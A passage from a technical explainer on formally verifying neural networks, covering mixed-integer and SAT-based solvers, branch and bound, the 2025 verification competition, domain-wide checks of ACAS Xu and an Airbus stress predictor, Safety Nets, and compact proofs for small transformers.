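The true maximum of g is 2. Each total runs from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (x + y)/2 + 1 and (x − y)/2 + 1. Their sum is x + 2, which reaches 3 at x = 1. At x = 1 and y = 0, both lines give 1.5, but each unit outputs 1. To prove that g stays below 2.5, a tool has to analyse the two units together or split the problem into cases.

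### Encoding the network exactly

One way to handle the cases is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be whole numbers. For an undecided unit with total h and output z, the encoding adds a variable b that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ u·b
- z ≤ h − l·(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ h. Together with z ≥ h, this forces z = h, and z ≥ 0 then requires h ≥ 0. If b = 0, the third inequality forces z = 0, and z ≥ h then requires h ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a talk from the aircraft maker Airbus, calls this the "big M" encoding, a traditional name for encodings that use large constants, here u and l, to switch an inequality off.

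Only undecided units need a variable b, so the region in the example needs only one. The maximum output is 0.601 for both values of b. If the tool adds the constraint that the output is at least 0.7, a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi finds that no input satisfies all the constraints, which proves the property. Tighter values of l and u usually make the solver faster, so tools compute bounds first.

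Satisfiability solvers can also give an exact answer. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It first searches for values that satisfy the linear part of the problem, while temporarily allowing some units to violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs those units one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only if the repairs keep failing.

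To search for an output above 0.7 in the example, the solver could start with x = 0.510 and a third unit that outputs 0. The network's output is then 1.102, but the unit's total is 0.005, so the unit should output 0.005. Correcting the unit's output lowers the network's output to 0.102. Moving x to 0.505 instead, which makes the total 0, lowers the network's output to 0.601. Both results are below 0.7. The solver then splits the problem into the case where the total is positive and the case where it is not, and finds that neither has a solution.

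The ACAS Xu networks were the main test for Reluplex. Each has 300 ReLU units, which could in principle be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex nevertheless proved the property about distant, slow intruders for 41 of the 45 networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some queries did not finish. Those run times are now of historical interest, but the results showed that proofs were possible for networks built for a practical task.

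Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. A more recent tool, NeuralSAT, combines bounds with clause learning, a technique from solvers for logic problems. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of active and inactive units cannot lead to a violation, it records a rule that lets the rest of the search skip that combination.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with division into cases:

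1. Put the whole query on a list.
2. Take a query from the list and compute a bound for it.
3. If the bound proves the property, discard that query.
4. If not, look for a counterexample. If there is one, stop, because the property is false.
5. Otherwise, split the query in two and put both parts on the list.
6. Repeat from step 2. An empty list means that the property is true.

The tool can split the range of an input, or it can split on an undecided unit by assuming that the unit is active in one part and inactive in the other.

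In the example network, cutting the region at x = 0.505 has both effects. To the left of the cut, the third unit is inactive and the output is 100.2x − 50, which rises from 0.100 to 0.601. To the right, the unit is active and the output is 51 − 99.8x, which falls from 0.601 to 0.102. The output is a straight line on each half, so linear bounds are exact.

For the function g and the limit 2.5, proving the property by fixing the units' states takes five queries. The whole query has a bound of 3, which is above the limit. If the first unit is inactive, the bound falls to 2 and that part is finished. If the first unit is active, the bound is still 3, so the tool also splits on the second unit. Both resulting parts have a bound of 2, which completes the proof.

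A bound that takes less computation usually needs more splits. Interval arithmetic on the right-hand half of the example region still gives a range of −0.399 to 1.102, because the second and third units both vary. A tool that uses only interval arithmetic and always splits in the middle has to examine nine intervals, the smallest 0.000625 wide, to prove the limit of 0.7. Linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 prove it without any splits.

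With several inputs, it also matters which one is cut. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The simpler one cuts the input with the widest range. The other multiplies the width of each range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and cuts the input with the largest product. If one input has a width of 1 and a coefficient of 1, and another has a width of 0.1 and a coefficient of 100, the first rule cuts the first input and the second rule cuts the second, which affects the bound ten times as much. They usually prefer the second rule, although it does not always do better.

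Fixing the states of units guarantees that the search ends. With K undecided units there are at most 2ᴷ combinations, and once every unit has a fixed state, the network is linear and needs no approximation. Cutting inputs does not give the same guarantee. Suppose the limit for the example network is exactly 0.601 and the region runs from 0.500 to 0.515. The peak lies a third of the way along, and repeated halving never cuts exactly there. A tool that uses a fixed slope of 0.5 will always have one piece around the peak whose bound is slightly above 0.601, so it will never finish, although it would finish for any higher limit.

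Most of the running time goes into computing bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found that bounds nearly always improve as α,β-CROWN fixes more units. In four of the five image classifiers they examined, at least 97 per cent of the paths through the tree of subproblems had no step that worsened the bound, compared with 72 per cent in the fifth. Their tool therefore fixes several units at once and searches for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 queries, its average time was 17 to 30 per cent lower than that of existing tools.

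### What a verdict means

| Method | Can prove the property | Can refute it | Always reaches a verdict, given enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for counterexamples | no | yes | no |
| Intervals, zonotopes, linear bounds | yes | no | no |
| Mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers | yes | yes | yes |
| Branch and bound on the states of units | yes | yes | yes |

The methods in the last two rows are complete for ReLU networks, and every method in the table that can prove a property is sound in exact arithmetic.

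An inconclusive result is not evidence for or against stability. In the example, interval arithmetic fails to prove a property that is true, and it would also fail if the limit were 0.5, which would make the property false.

The computed limits are still valid, so the developer knows that the output never exceeds 1.102 in the region, which may be enough for another purpose. To find out whether the output stays within the original limit, the developer can choose a tighter method, divide the region or allow more time.

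### Why the problem is hard in theory

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input in a given region is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Proving that there is no counterexample is the complementary problem and is no easier. Singh and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for networks with arbitrary functions in place of the ReLU, so no method can be complete for all of them.

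The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, every clause has three parts, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that all the clauses are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(C − A − B)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network can then be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Since a continuous region also contains inputs such as 0.5, a second output adds up ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) for every letter. This expression is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that brings the first output to 1 while the second stays at 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A tool that answered every region query quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

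The 2025 competition included a set of queries built on this principle. It contained 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, each with 2 to 100 letters. Since the right answers are known, the set also exposes tools that make mistakes.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, and a particular query can be far easier. The difficulty depends on how many units are undecided in the region (one of four in the example) and on the number of inputs. If a network has five inputs and a single layer of 300 units, the units can take at most about 20 billion combinations of states, not 10⁹⁰, because 300 flat boundaries cannot cut five-dimensional space into more pieces than that. Further layers add more combinations, but most tools examine only a small fraction of them. Ren and colleagues list search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for their five image classifiers.

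Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. Singh and colleagues point out that a method can succeed on a large network and fail on a smaller one, partly because of how the networks were trained. The way a network is written also matters. Any number h equals ReLU(h − t) − ReLU(t − h) + t, so two undecided units can replace one that is always active without changing any output. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied some of the competition's queries, rewrites networks to turn decided units into undecided ones.

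### The 2025 competition

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025. One withdrew, and the organisers ranked the other seven.

| Place | Tool | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound |
| 4 | CORA | zonotopes with splitting of inputs and units |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, which bound each unit by a triangle |
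| 6 | nnenum | star sets |
| 7 | SobolBox | sampling and local search |

SobolBox can report that a property holds without proving it, and its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. According to a message from VNN-COMP, the organisers scored the tools both with and without a small tolerance because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, and the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions between the two rankings. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who help to develop α,β-CROWN, state in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won every year from 2021 to 2025.

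The tools ran on 16 regular and 9 additional sets of queries. Each query had its own time limit, and the limits within a set could total at most six hours. The limit was 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, 100 seconds for each query on two sets of small colour photographs, and 20 seconds for each of 1,080 queries about classifying sentences.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* also describes what each query covers. Only some of the queries cover a region chosen without reference to a sample.

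| Set of queries | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| TLL Verify Bench, artificial networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | the whole square from −2 to 2 on each axis |
| SAT ReLU, logic puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | every input from 0 to 1 |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a controlled drone | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped sets of states |
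| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | a box around variants of one sentence |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image |

The queries in the first four rows cover regions of the input space, but apart from the artificial puzzles, they concern networks with at most six inputs. The queries on large image networks all start from a sample, so a tool's success with a network of 138 million parameters does not mean that it could check a whole domain of photographs. The set on the bearing-life estimator is a partial exception to this pattern, because its "if-then" properties specify ranges for a network with 400 to 800 inputs.

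The ranking also does not show what share of the queries a tool can solve. On each set, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive points in proportion. If the best tool solves 40 of 100 queries and another solves 20, they score 100 and 50. They would receive the same scores if they had solved 100 and 50 queries.

Even a raw share would need careful interpretation, because the people who propose the queries often filter them. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images for which plain linear bounds already give a proof, so a tool's share would be lower than on ordinary images. It keeps some queries with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent, to catch tools that report false proofs. The TLL set uses randomly generated limits and is weighted towards false properties.

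Developers outside the competition can run the same checks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run them from MATLAB, starting with the first 2026 release.

### A stress predictor at Airbus

In an industrial study at Airbus, *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) measured how much time a developer saves by first trying methods that need little computation. They examined research prototypes of a network that predicts the stress in parts of an aircraft from the loads on it. The network replaces a physical simulation that is too slow for everyday use. Airbus wants these predictions to plan maintenance for each aircraft individually, instead of assuming the worst case for a whole fleet. The network has 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each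 and 81 outputs.

The required property is stability around a test point x. Each input may vary by up to 5 per cent of its value. An output whose absolute value at x is more than 10 may then change by at most 5 per cent, and any other output may change by at most 1. The point is stable only if all 81 outputs stay within these limits. Before formal methods were available, Airbus checked this by drawing random inputs around each point.

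Under these tolerances, an input of zero cannot vary at all, because 5 per cent of zero is zero. An output of 10 is allowed to change by 1, but an output of 10.1 by only about 0.5. This drop may partly explain why most of the counterexamples involved outputs above 10, although Ducoffe and colleagues say only that the requirement for low stresses is conservative enough that the network almost never breaks it.

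The stability of 1,000 test points was checked in three stages. Projected gradient descent first searched for violations of each output's upper and lower limits. Where it found none, CROWN computed linear bounds to try to prove stability. A mixed-integer solver then handled the remaining points, with a limit of 300 seconds per point. One mixed-integer problem covered all 81 outputs, because it required only that at least one of the 162 limits be broken.

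The results for two versions of the network, one trained with 2 passes through the data and one with 500, were as follows.

| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the attack found a counterexample | 442 | 448 |
| Points that the linear bounds proved stable | 554 | 529 |
| Points that the solver proved stable | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the attack followed by the solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
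| Time for the linear bounds followed by the solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Every point received a verdict, and no query reached the time limit. The three stages together were 16 times as fast as the solver alone for the first network and about 3 times as fast for the second. For the second network, the solver spent 307 of the 320 seconds on the last 23 points, 2.3 per cent of all points.

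Leaving out the attack added the most time for the first network. Linear bounds cannot show that a point is unstable, so all 442 unstable points went to the solver, which had to find the counterexamples itself. The attack found every unstable point in both networks, but this could only be confirmed by the solver's proofs for the remaining points, and it may not hold for other networks. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find, and the checks to take longer, as they train the networks to be more stable.

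Longer training made the proofs harder without making the network more stable. The linear bounds left 23 points undecided, compared with 4 before. Some of the 81 outputs were much easier to attack than others, and Ducoffe reports that about 40 per cent of the outputs cause problems. She also describes certified training, which includes the bounds in the training objective. For five of the problematic outputs, it lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 10 per cent compared with the earlier models.

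The study took only minutes on an ordinary computer, but Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline does not prove stability over a continuous input domain.

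## Covering the whole domain

A developer can prove a property over a whole domain by dividing the domain into cells and proving the property in each one. The cells must together contain every input in the domain. If no violation is known but some cells remain undecided, it is still unknown whether the property holds over the whole domain.

Cells may overlap or extend beyond the domain, but they must not leave gaps. Rounding can create gaps. If a script divides the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds and saves the cells as 0 to 0.333, 0.334 to 0.666 and 0.667 to 1, no proof covers the input 0.3335. The script can avoid this by using the same stored number as the upper end of one cell and the lower end of the next.

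### The refinement loop

The procedure is branch and bound, applied to the whole domain instead of a single region. The tool starts with a set of cells, records those it has proved and splits the undecided ones into smaller cells. It stops when it finds a violation, no undecided cells remain, the undecided cells reach a minimum size, or time runs out.

Suppose the example network must never output more than 0.3. The tool starts with ten equal cells and uses linear bounds. It tests the centre of each undecided cell, then cuts that cell in half. One cell is undecided in each round.

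| Round | Undecided cell | Output at its centre | Share of the domain proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.110 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.105 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.525 | 0.1025 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.5125 | 0.476 | 98.75% |

The centre tested in round 4 lies in the spike, so the property is false, even though valid proofs cover 98.75 per cent of the domain. A developer who stopped after round 3 would have proofs for 97.5 per cent of the domain and no counterexample.

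### How the cost grows

Dividing each of d attributes into k parts makes kᵈ cells. MathWorks divided the five ACAS Xu inputs into 12 parts each and needed 16.1 seconds to check the advisory in all 248,832 cells. If the time per cell stays the same, finer grids would take much longer:

| Parts per attribute | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 248,832 | 16 seconds |
| 24 | 7,962,624 | 9 minutes |
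| 48 | 254,803,968 | 4.6 hours |
| 100 | 10,000,000,000 | 7.5 days |

Adding inputs increases the computation even faster. The Airbus stress predictor has 216 inputs, and even halving each input's range would make about 10⁶⁵ cells. The cells are independent, so many processors can share the work, but no practical number of processors could check that many cells.

Refining only the undecided cells saves some of this work. MathWorks' run left 160,498 cells undecided. Halving each of them in every attribute makes 5.1 million new cells, compared with 8.0 million if the developer starts again with 24 parts per attribute. Halving them in one well-chosen attribute makes only 320,996.

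If the property concerns a label, cells that contain the boundary between labels stay undecided, because the label changes inside them. A flat boundary at right angles to one attribute passes through kᵈ⁻¹ cells. In five dimensions, that is 20,736 cells with 12 parts per attribute (8.3 per cent of the total) and 331,776 cells with 24 parts (4.2 per cent). Halving the cell width therefore halves the undecided share but leaves 16 times as many undecided cells. The share never reaches zero, so the developer has to set a minimum cell size or claim the property only for regions away from the boundary.

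Relations between the inputs can reduce the number of cells to check. In the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace notes that developers commonly combine the input ranges seen in the training data into a box, as if the inputs were independent. Sensor readings in aircraft are often strongly correlated, so much of the box never occurs. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which current tools can handle directly. Suppose two inputs between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 0.1. If the domain is divided into 100 square cells with sides of 0.1, 28 of them cover every possible pair of values, and the tool can skip the other 72. As with any domain derived from data, the case for skipping cells is only as strong as the evidence that those combinations cannot occur.

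### Cuts that follow the network

Cuts at right angles to the attributes can suit a network badly. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a two-unit network that outputs the larger of two inputs x and y between 0 and 1:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The output never exceeds 1. The second unit is undecided wherever a cell contains inputs on both sides of the diagonal y = x, and in that case linear bounds overshoot. Over the whole square they give an upper limit of 1.5. If the tool keeps halving the range of x and looks at the part nearest 1, the limit after n cuts is

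1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

This is 1.33 after one cut and 1.008 after seven, but it never reaches 1.

Hjort and Rezine cut along the diagonal instead. The output is y on one side and x on the other, so two pieces are enough for the proof. In general, their method picks an undecided unit, takes the linear bounds on its total, and places the cut where a bound equals zero. The unit then has a fixed state on at least one side. If the two bounds differ, the unit may still be undecided in a third piece.

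On the ACAS Xu networks, slanted cuts reportedly require up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that cuts one input at a time. The time saved is not proportional, because for each slanted cut the tool must solve small optimisation problems to find the new limits of the inputs. The method also has no general guarantee of finishing. Still, it shows that part of the computation needed to cover a domain depends on the shape of the cells, which the developer can change.

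### The MathWorks run on ACAS Xu

MathWorks checked a whole stated domain with its own tool and published the run with the first 2026 release of MATLAB. The run divides the domain into large cells, each covering about 5,063 feet of distance, 30 degrees of each angle, 92 feet per second of ownship speed and 100 feet per second of intruder speed. Each of the nearest cells therefore includes both an intruder at the ownship's position and one almost a mile away.

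For each cell, the program computed the network's advisory at the centre, then tried to prove that the network gives the same advisory throughout the cell.

| Verdict | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 88,334 | 35.5% |
| Refuted | 0 | 0% |
| Undecided | 160,498 | 64.5% |

The advisory was "clear of conflict" in every proved cell. All cells have the same volume, so a developer may report that this network provably outputs "clear of conflict" throughout 35.5 per cent of the domain by volume. The report should give the number of undecided cells and name the network, because the run covered only one of the 45 networks.

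The network is not necessarily unstable in the other 64.5 per cent. Some of those cells probably have a single advisory that the bounds were too loose to prove, and dividing them into smaller cells would settle many of them.

Even if no cells are refuted, some may be unstable. The expected label was the network's own output at the cell's centre, so the centre could never count as a violation. If the network gives more than one advisory across the box, the advisory must change inside at least one undecided cell, because the domain is connected.

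The 35.5 per cent figure gives an intruder at 50,000 feet the same weight as one at 500 feet, and weights every combination of speeds equally, so it is not a percentage of flights. The proofs also do not establish that "clear of conflict" is the right advisory in the proved cells. MathWorks notes that a developer who knows the correct labels at the cell centres can supply those instead. Even then, a proof shows correctness only if the correct advisory is the same throughout each cell.

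### Nearby inputs in different cells

A grid check of the scores bounds how far they can vary inside one cell, but two nearby inputs can lie in different cells. The MathWorks grid, for example, has a cut at a distance of about 5,063 feet, so no cell contains intruders at both 5,060 and 5,070 feet. The proofs for "clear of conflict" do not have this problem. All the proved cells have the same label, so any two inputs in them have the same advisory, even if they lie in different cells.

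MathWorks describes comparing scores across the cuts by adding grids shifted by half a cell. For one attribute with cells of width w, two inputs at most w/2 apart share a cell of the original grid if there is no cut between them. If there is a cut at c between them, both lie between c − w/2 and c + w/2, which is one cell of the shifted grid.

With several attributes, a cut may separate the two inputs in some attributes but not in others, so the check needs a grid for every combination of shifted and unshifted attributes. ACAS Xu has five attributes and therefore needs 2⁵ = 32 grids. Together, these catch every pair of inputs that differ by at most half a cell in each attribute, which is about 2,532 feet, 15 degrees, 46 feet per second for the ownship's speed and 50 feet per second for the intruder's. A pair slightly further apart can be missed, because a cut of the original grid and a cut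 of the shifted grid may both lie between the two inputs.

MathWorks' printed code does not match this description. It multiplies a list of zeros and ones by the full cell width, which shifts each grid by a whole cell. The shifted cells coincide with original ones, apart from a layer at the edge that the code removes. If MathWorks ran the code as printed, it checked the same cells repeatedly and never examined one that spans an original cut.

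The log of the run does not show which shift MathWorks used. With either shift, each shifted attribute has 11 cells instead of 12, which gives 23⁵ = 6,436,343 cells in total and matches the 1,572 batches in the log. The largest variation in any cell was 205,590 both before and after MathWorks added the extra grids. Repeating the same cells would produce this result, but so would a correct run in which the widest bounds were in the original grid. The figure is therefore safe to use only for two inputs in the same original cell. Multiplying the shift by 0.5 would correct the code, and the rerun should take about 481 seconds, the time MathWorks reports for the original run.

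Without further computation, the original run also supports a weaker limit for inputs in different cells. If two inputs differ by at most one cell width in every attribute, their cells share at least one point, z. Each score changes by at most 205,590 between the first input and z, and by at most another 205,590 between z and the second input, so the total change is at most 411,180. This limit is twice as large, but it covers pairs up to a whole cell apart. It does not cover pairs on opposite sides of the jump from π to −π, because their numerical values are far apart.

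### Bounding the error in each cell

When the right answer is known throughout the domain, the developer can check correctness instead of stability. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) does this with a method called Tiler. Its example is a network that estimates, from a picture of a road, the camera's sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle.

The pictures have 32 by 32 pixels, so dividing the range of each of the 1,024 pixels is out of the question. Yang and Rinard divide the possible camera positions instead, which have only two attributes: an offset from −40 to 40 units (about 2 metres either way) and an angle from −60 to 60 degrees. For each cell of positions, the method:

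1. finds the lowest and highest correct values, l and u, which follow directly from the positions in the cell;
2. computes a box that contains every picture the camera could take from those positions;
3. bounds the network's output over that box, giving limits l′ and u′;
4. calculates the largest possible error in the cell, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The largest of these values over all cells bounds the error for every picture in the domain. Suppose the offset in one cell runs from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output from 9.8 to 10.4. The error is then at most max(0.4, 0.3) = 0.4. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1 in this cell, because the calculation compares the correct value at one end of the cell with the output at the other. Smaller cells reduce this excess.

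Yang and Rinard report that the network is accurate over the vast majority of positions and that they could bound its largest error anywhere in the domain. The number of cells grows with the number of attributes that describe the scene, not the number of pixels. The proof covers only pictures of their idealised scene, which has a flat road, lines of fixed brightness and a black sky. Adding shadows, bends and other cars would add attributes and multiply the cells.

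Collins Aerospace has applied a similar approach to avionics. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes dividing the input space into regions of various sizes and using abstract interpretation to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point of each region. Where a proof fails, the method samples or generates new data in that region and divides it further, following rules meant to limit the amount of new data. Clavière reports verifying an avionics function this way, and restricts the method to networks that approximate functions of a few inputs over a bounded and well-defined space.

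New data help because each data point provides another correct value. Between data points, the developer also needs a limit on how fast the correct value can change, because without one the correct function could spike there, just as the network can.

Clavière presents this as a guarantee of generalisation that, unlike the usual statistical bounds, needs no confidence level. This is accurate if the regions cover the whole input space, since every unseen input then lies in a region with a proof.

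### Safety Nets

When a collision-avoidance network imitates a lookup table, the table's output is the right answer, but the network will usually disagree with it somewhere. A Safety Net is a small table of exceptions that overrides the network in those places. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) review the idea's history and build new versions.

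Damour and colleagues introduced Safety Nets in 2021, using part of ACAS Xu. They fixed the time until loss of vertical separation at zero, the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. They divided the space of the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes along the input values in the lookup table. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. They first used DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds, and then exact solvers for the boxes it left undecided. If they could not prove consistency for a box, they stored the table's entries for it.

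During operation, a checking program looks up the current input. If the input lies in a stored box, the system uses the table's answer; otherwise, it runs the network. The system treats an undecided box as if the network were wrong there, so the box only takes up memory. The combined system therefore has a complete guarantee even though the proof is incomplete, provided that the developer has the right answer for every undecided box.

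Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of the time. The stored exceptions took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with about 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks.

The 2026 study instead runs the networks on every grid point of two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal avoidance and VCAS for vertical avoidance. It uses the complete tables for training, validation and testing. This is acceptable because the grid points are the whole of the stated domain, so there are no unseen inputs. It would be a serious mistake if the aim were to predict performance on unseen inputs.

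| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Share on which the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

At these rates, HCAS would have about 7,500 exceptions and VCAS about 814,000. On an ordinary processor, the combined systems take 20 and 46 microseconds to produce an advisory, far less than the one second available.

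Christensen and colleagues put the memory savings at almost a thousandfold for HCAS and slightly more than tenfold for VCAS, relative to a system based entirely on tables, which needs at least 4 GiB. But the 4 GiB figure refers to much larger tables. Storing only the advisory for each HCAS and VCAS grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB respectively, less than the Safety Nets, and would give the same advisories. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, and they call the work a demonstration of the method. Whether the method saves memory in practice depends on the full ACAS Xu specification, for which they estimate about 1.2 billion states per network.

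The sweep of grid points is also a weaker check than the proofs over boxes, because a network can match the table at every corner of a box and still give a different advisory inside it. The example network similarly passes at every multiple of 0.01 despite its spike. In HCAS, each angle has 41 grid values over a full circle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the sweep checks no angle in between.

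Christensen and colleagues deal with this as Jia and Rinard did, by rounding every sensor reading to the nearest grid point. This leaves open whether the advisory for that grid point is right for the actual situation. With 9 degrees between grid values, rounding can shift an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. The original table-based system instead interpolates, blending the scores of the surrounding grid points, so the two systems can give different advisories for the same reading. The guarantee of complete agreement therefore applies only to the grid, and Christensen and colleagues leave extending it to the continuous space for later work.

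### Finite token domains

Checking every input is also possible for a small network that reads tokens. A vocabulary of v tokens gives vᴷ sequences of length K. With 64 tokens, there are 16,777,216 sequences of length 4, which a computer can check quickly, but about 10³⁶ sequences of length 20, which is too many to check.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest number in a sequence. These networks learned to pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that received the most attention.

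Knowing this procedure reduces the number of cases the proof has to check. The attention step computes a weighted average over the positions, and the last token determines the weights. Once the largest token and the last token are fixed, no mixture of other tokens can do more harm than filling the remaining positions with the single most harmful token. Roughly speaking, the proof therefore has to consider combinations of three tokens instead of all sequences. With 64 tokens, there are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, a sixty-fourth of the number of sequences of length 4. This limit stays the same for longer sequences, although each combination takes more arithmetic.

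Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds on accuracy, and proofs based on a more faithful account of what the network does gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, although in practice they partly cancel out. For example, 100 independent errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that ignores the signs has to allow for a total of 1.

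The result is a lower bound on the share of sequences the network gets right, which is weaker than a stability criterion unless the bound is 100 per cent. If the proved bound were 95 per cent for sequences of length 4, the network could still be wrong on up to 838,860 of them, and the bound would not show which ones.

Later work applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved that 45 per cent of the networks they trained were at least 95 per cent accurate, using less computation than checking every input would take. A full check takes almost no time at this size, so the proofs are more valuable as a test of whether the researchers understand the network. Both tasks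 have an exact rule for the right answer, which most language tasks do not.

### Measuring the share that fails

If a domain-wide proof is out of reach, or the property turns out to be false, the developer may want to know how much of the domain is affected. The refinement loop can answer this too if it continues after finding a counterexample. Besides proving that some cells contain no violation, it can prove that others contain nothing else. The share of the domain that fails then lies between two limits:

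share of cells that fail throughout ≤ failing share ≤ 1 − share of proved cells.

In the example with a limit of 0.3, the loop stopped with one undecided cell, from 0.5 to 0.5125, so the failing share was at most 1.25 per cent. If that cell is cut into eight equal parts, three fail throughout, three are proved and two remain undecided, which puts the failing share between 0.47 and 0.78 per cent. Further cuts narrow the range towards the exact value of 0.60 per cent. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) similarly computes lower and upper limits on a probability and refines them step by step.

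Counting the violating inputs in a finite domain exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds, because a count of zero proves the property. In a continuous domain, the network is linear on each piece where every unit has a fixed state, so the violating inputs in that piece form a shape with flat sides. A tool can add up the volumes of these shapes, but there may be a huge number of them, and computing the volume of even one is hard when the domain has many dimensions.

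Sampling the undecided cells takes less computation to narrow the range. In the MathWorks run, the share of the domain in which the advisory differs from "clear of conflict" is between 0 and 64.5 per cent. If a tester draws 1,000 random inputs from the undecided cells and 200 of them produce another advisory, the estimate for the whole domain is 20 per cent of 64.5, or 12.9 per cent. The statistical margin for 1,000 draws is 3.9 percentage points within the undecided cells, but it shrinks to 2.5 points for the whole domain because the proofs rule out a different advisory in the other 35.5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the share is therefore at most 15.4 per cent.

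All these figures measure volume. To make a claim about operation, the developer needs the probability mass of the proved region. A tester can estimate this with the separate sample that Walker and Lomuscio describe. A developer who publishes a proved share should therefore state whether it is a share of volume, recorded inputs or expected future inputs.

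## Comparing every pair of nearby inputs

Proofs about separate cells establish properties of single inputs. The stability property for pairs requires that two inputs differing by at most ε produce outputs differing by at most δ, and those two inputs may lie in different cells. A tool can check this property by analysing two copies of the network side by side, without dividing the domain D.

### Two linked copies

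Researchers call such properties relational, or two-safety properties, because a counterexample consists of two runs of the network.

The tool turns the comparison into one query by building a larger network from two copies of f with the same weights. The first copy receives x, the second receives x + d, and the combined network outputs f(x + d) − f(x). The query is whether this output stays between −δ and δ for every x in D and every d whose entries lie between −ε and ε, provided that x + d is also in D. Only the condition that x + d is in D distinguishes this from an ordinary region query. Because that condition is linear, most methods for single regions can handle it.

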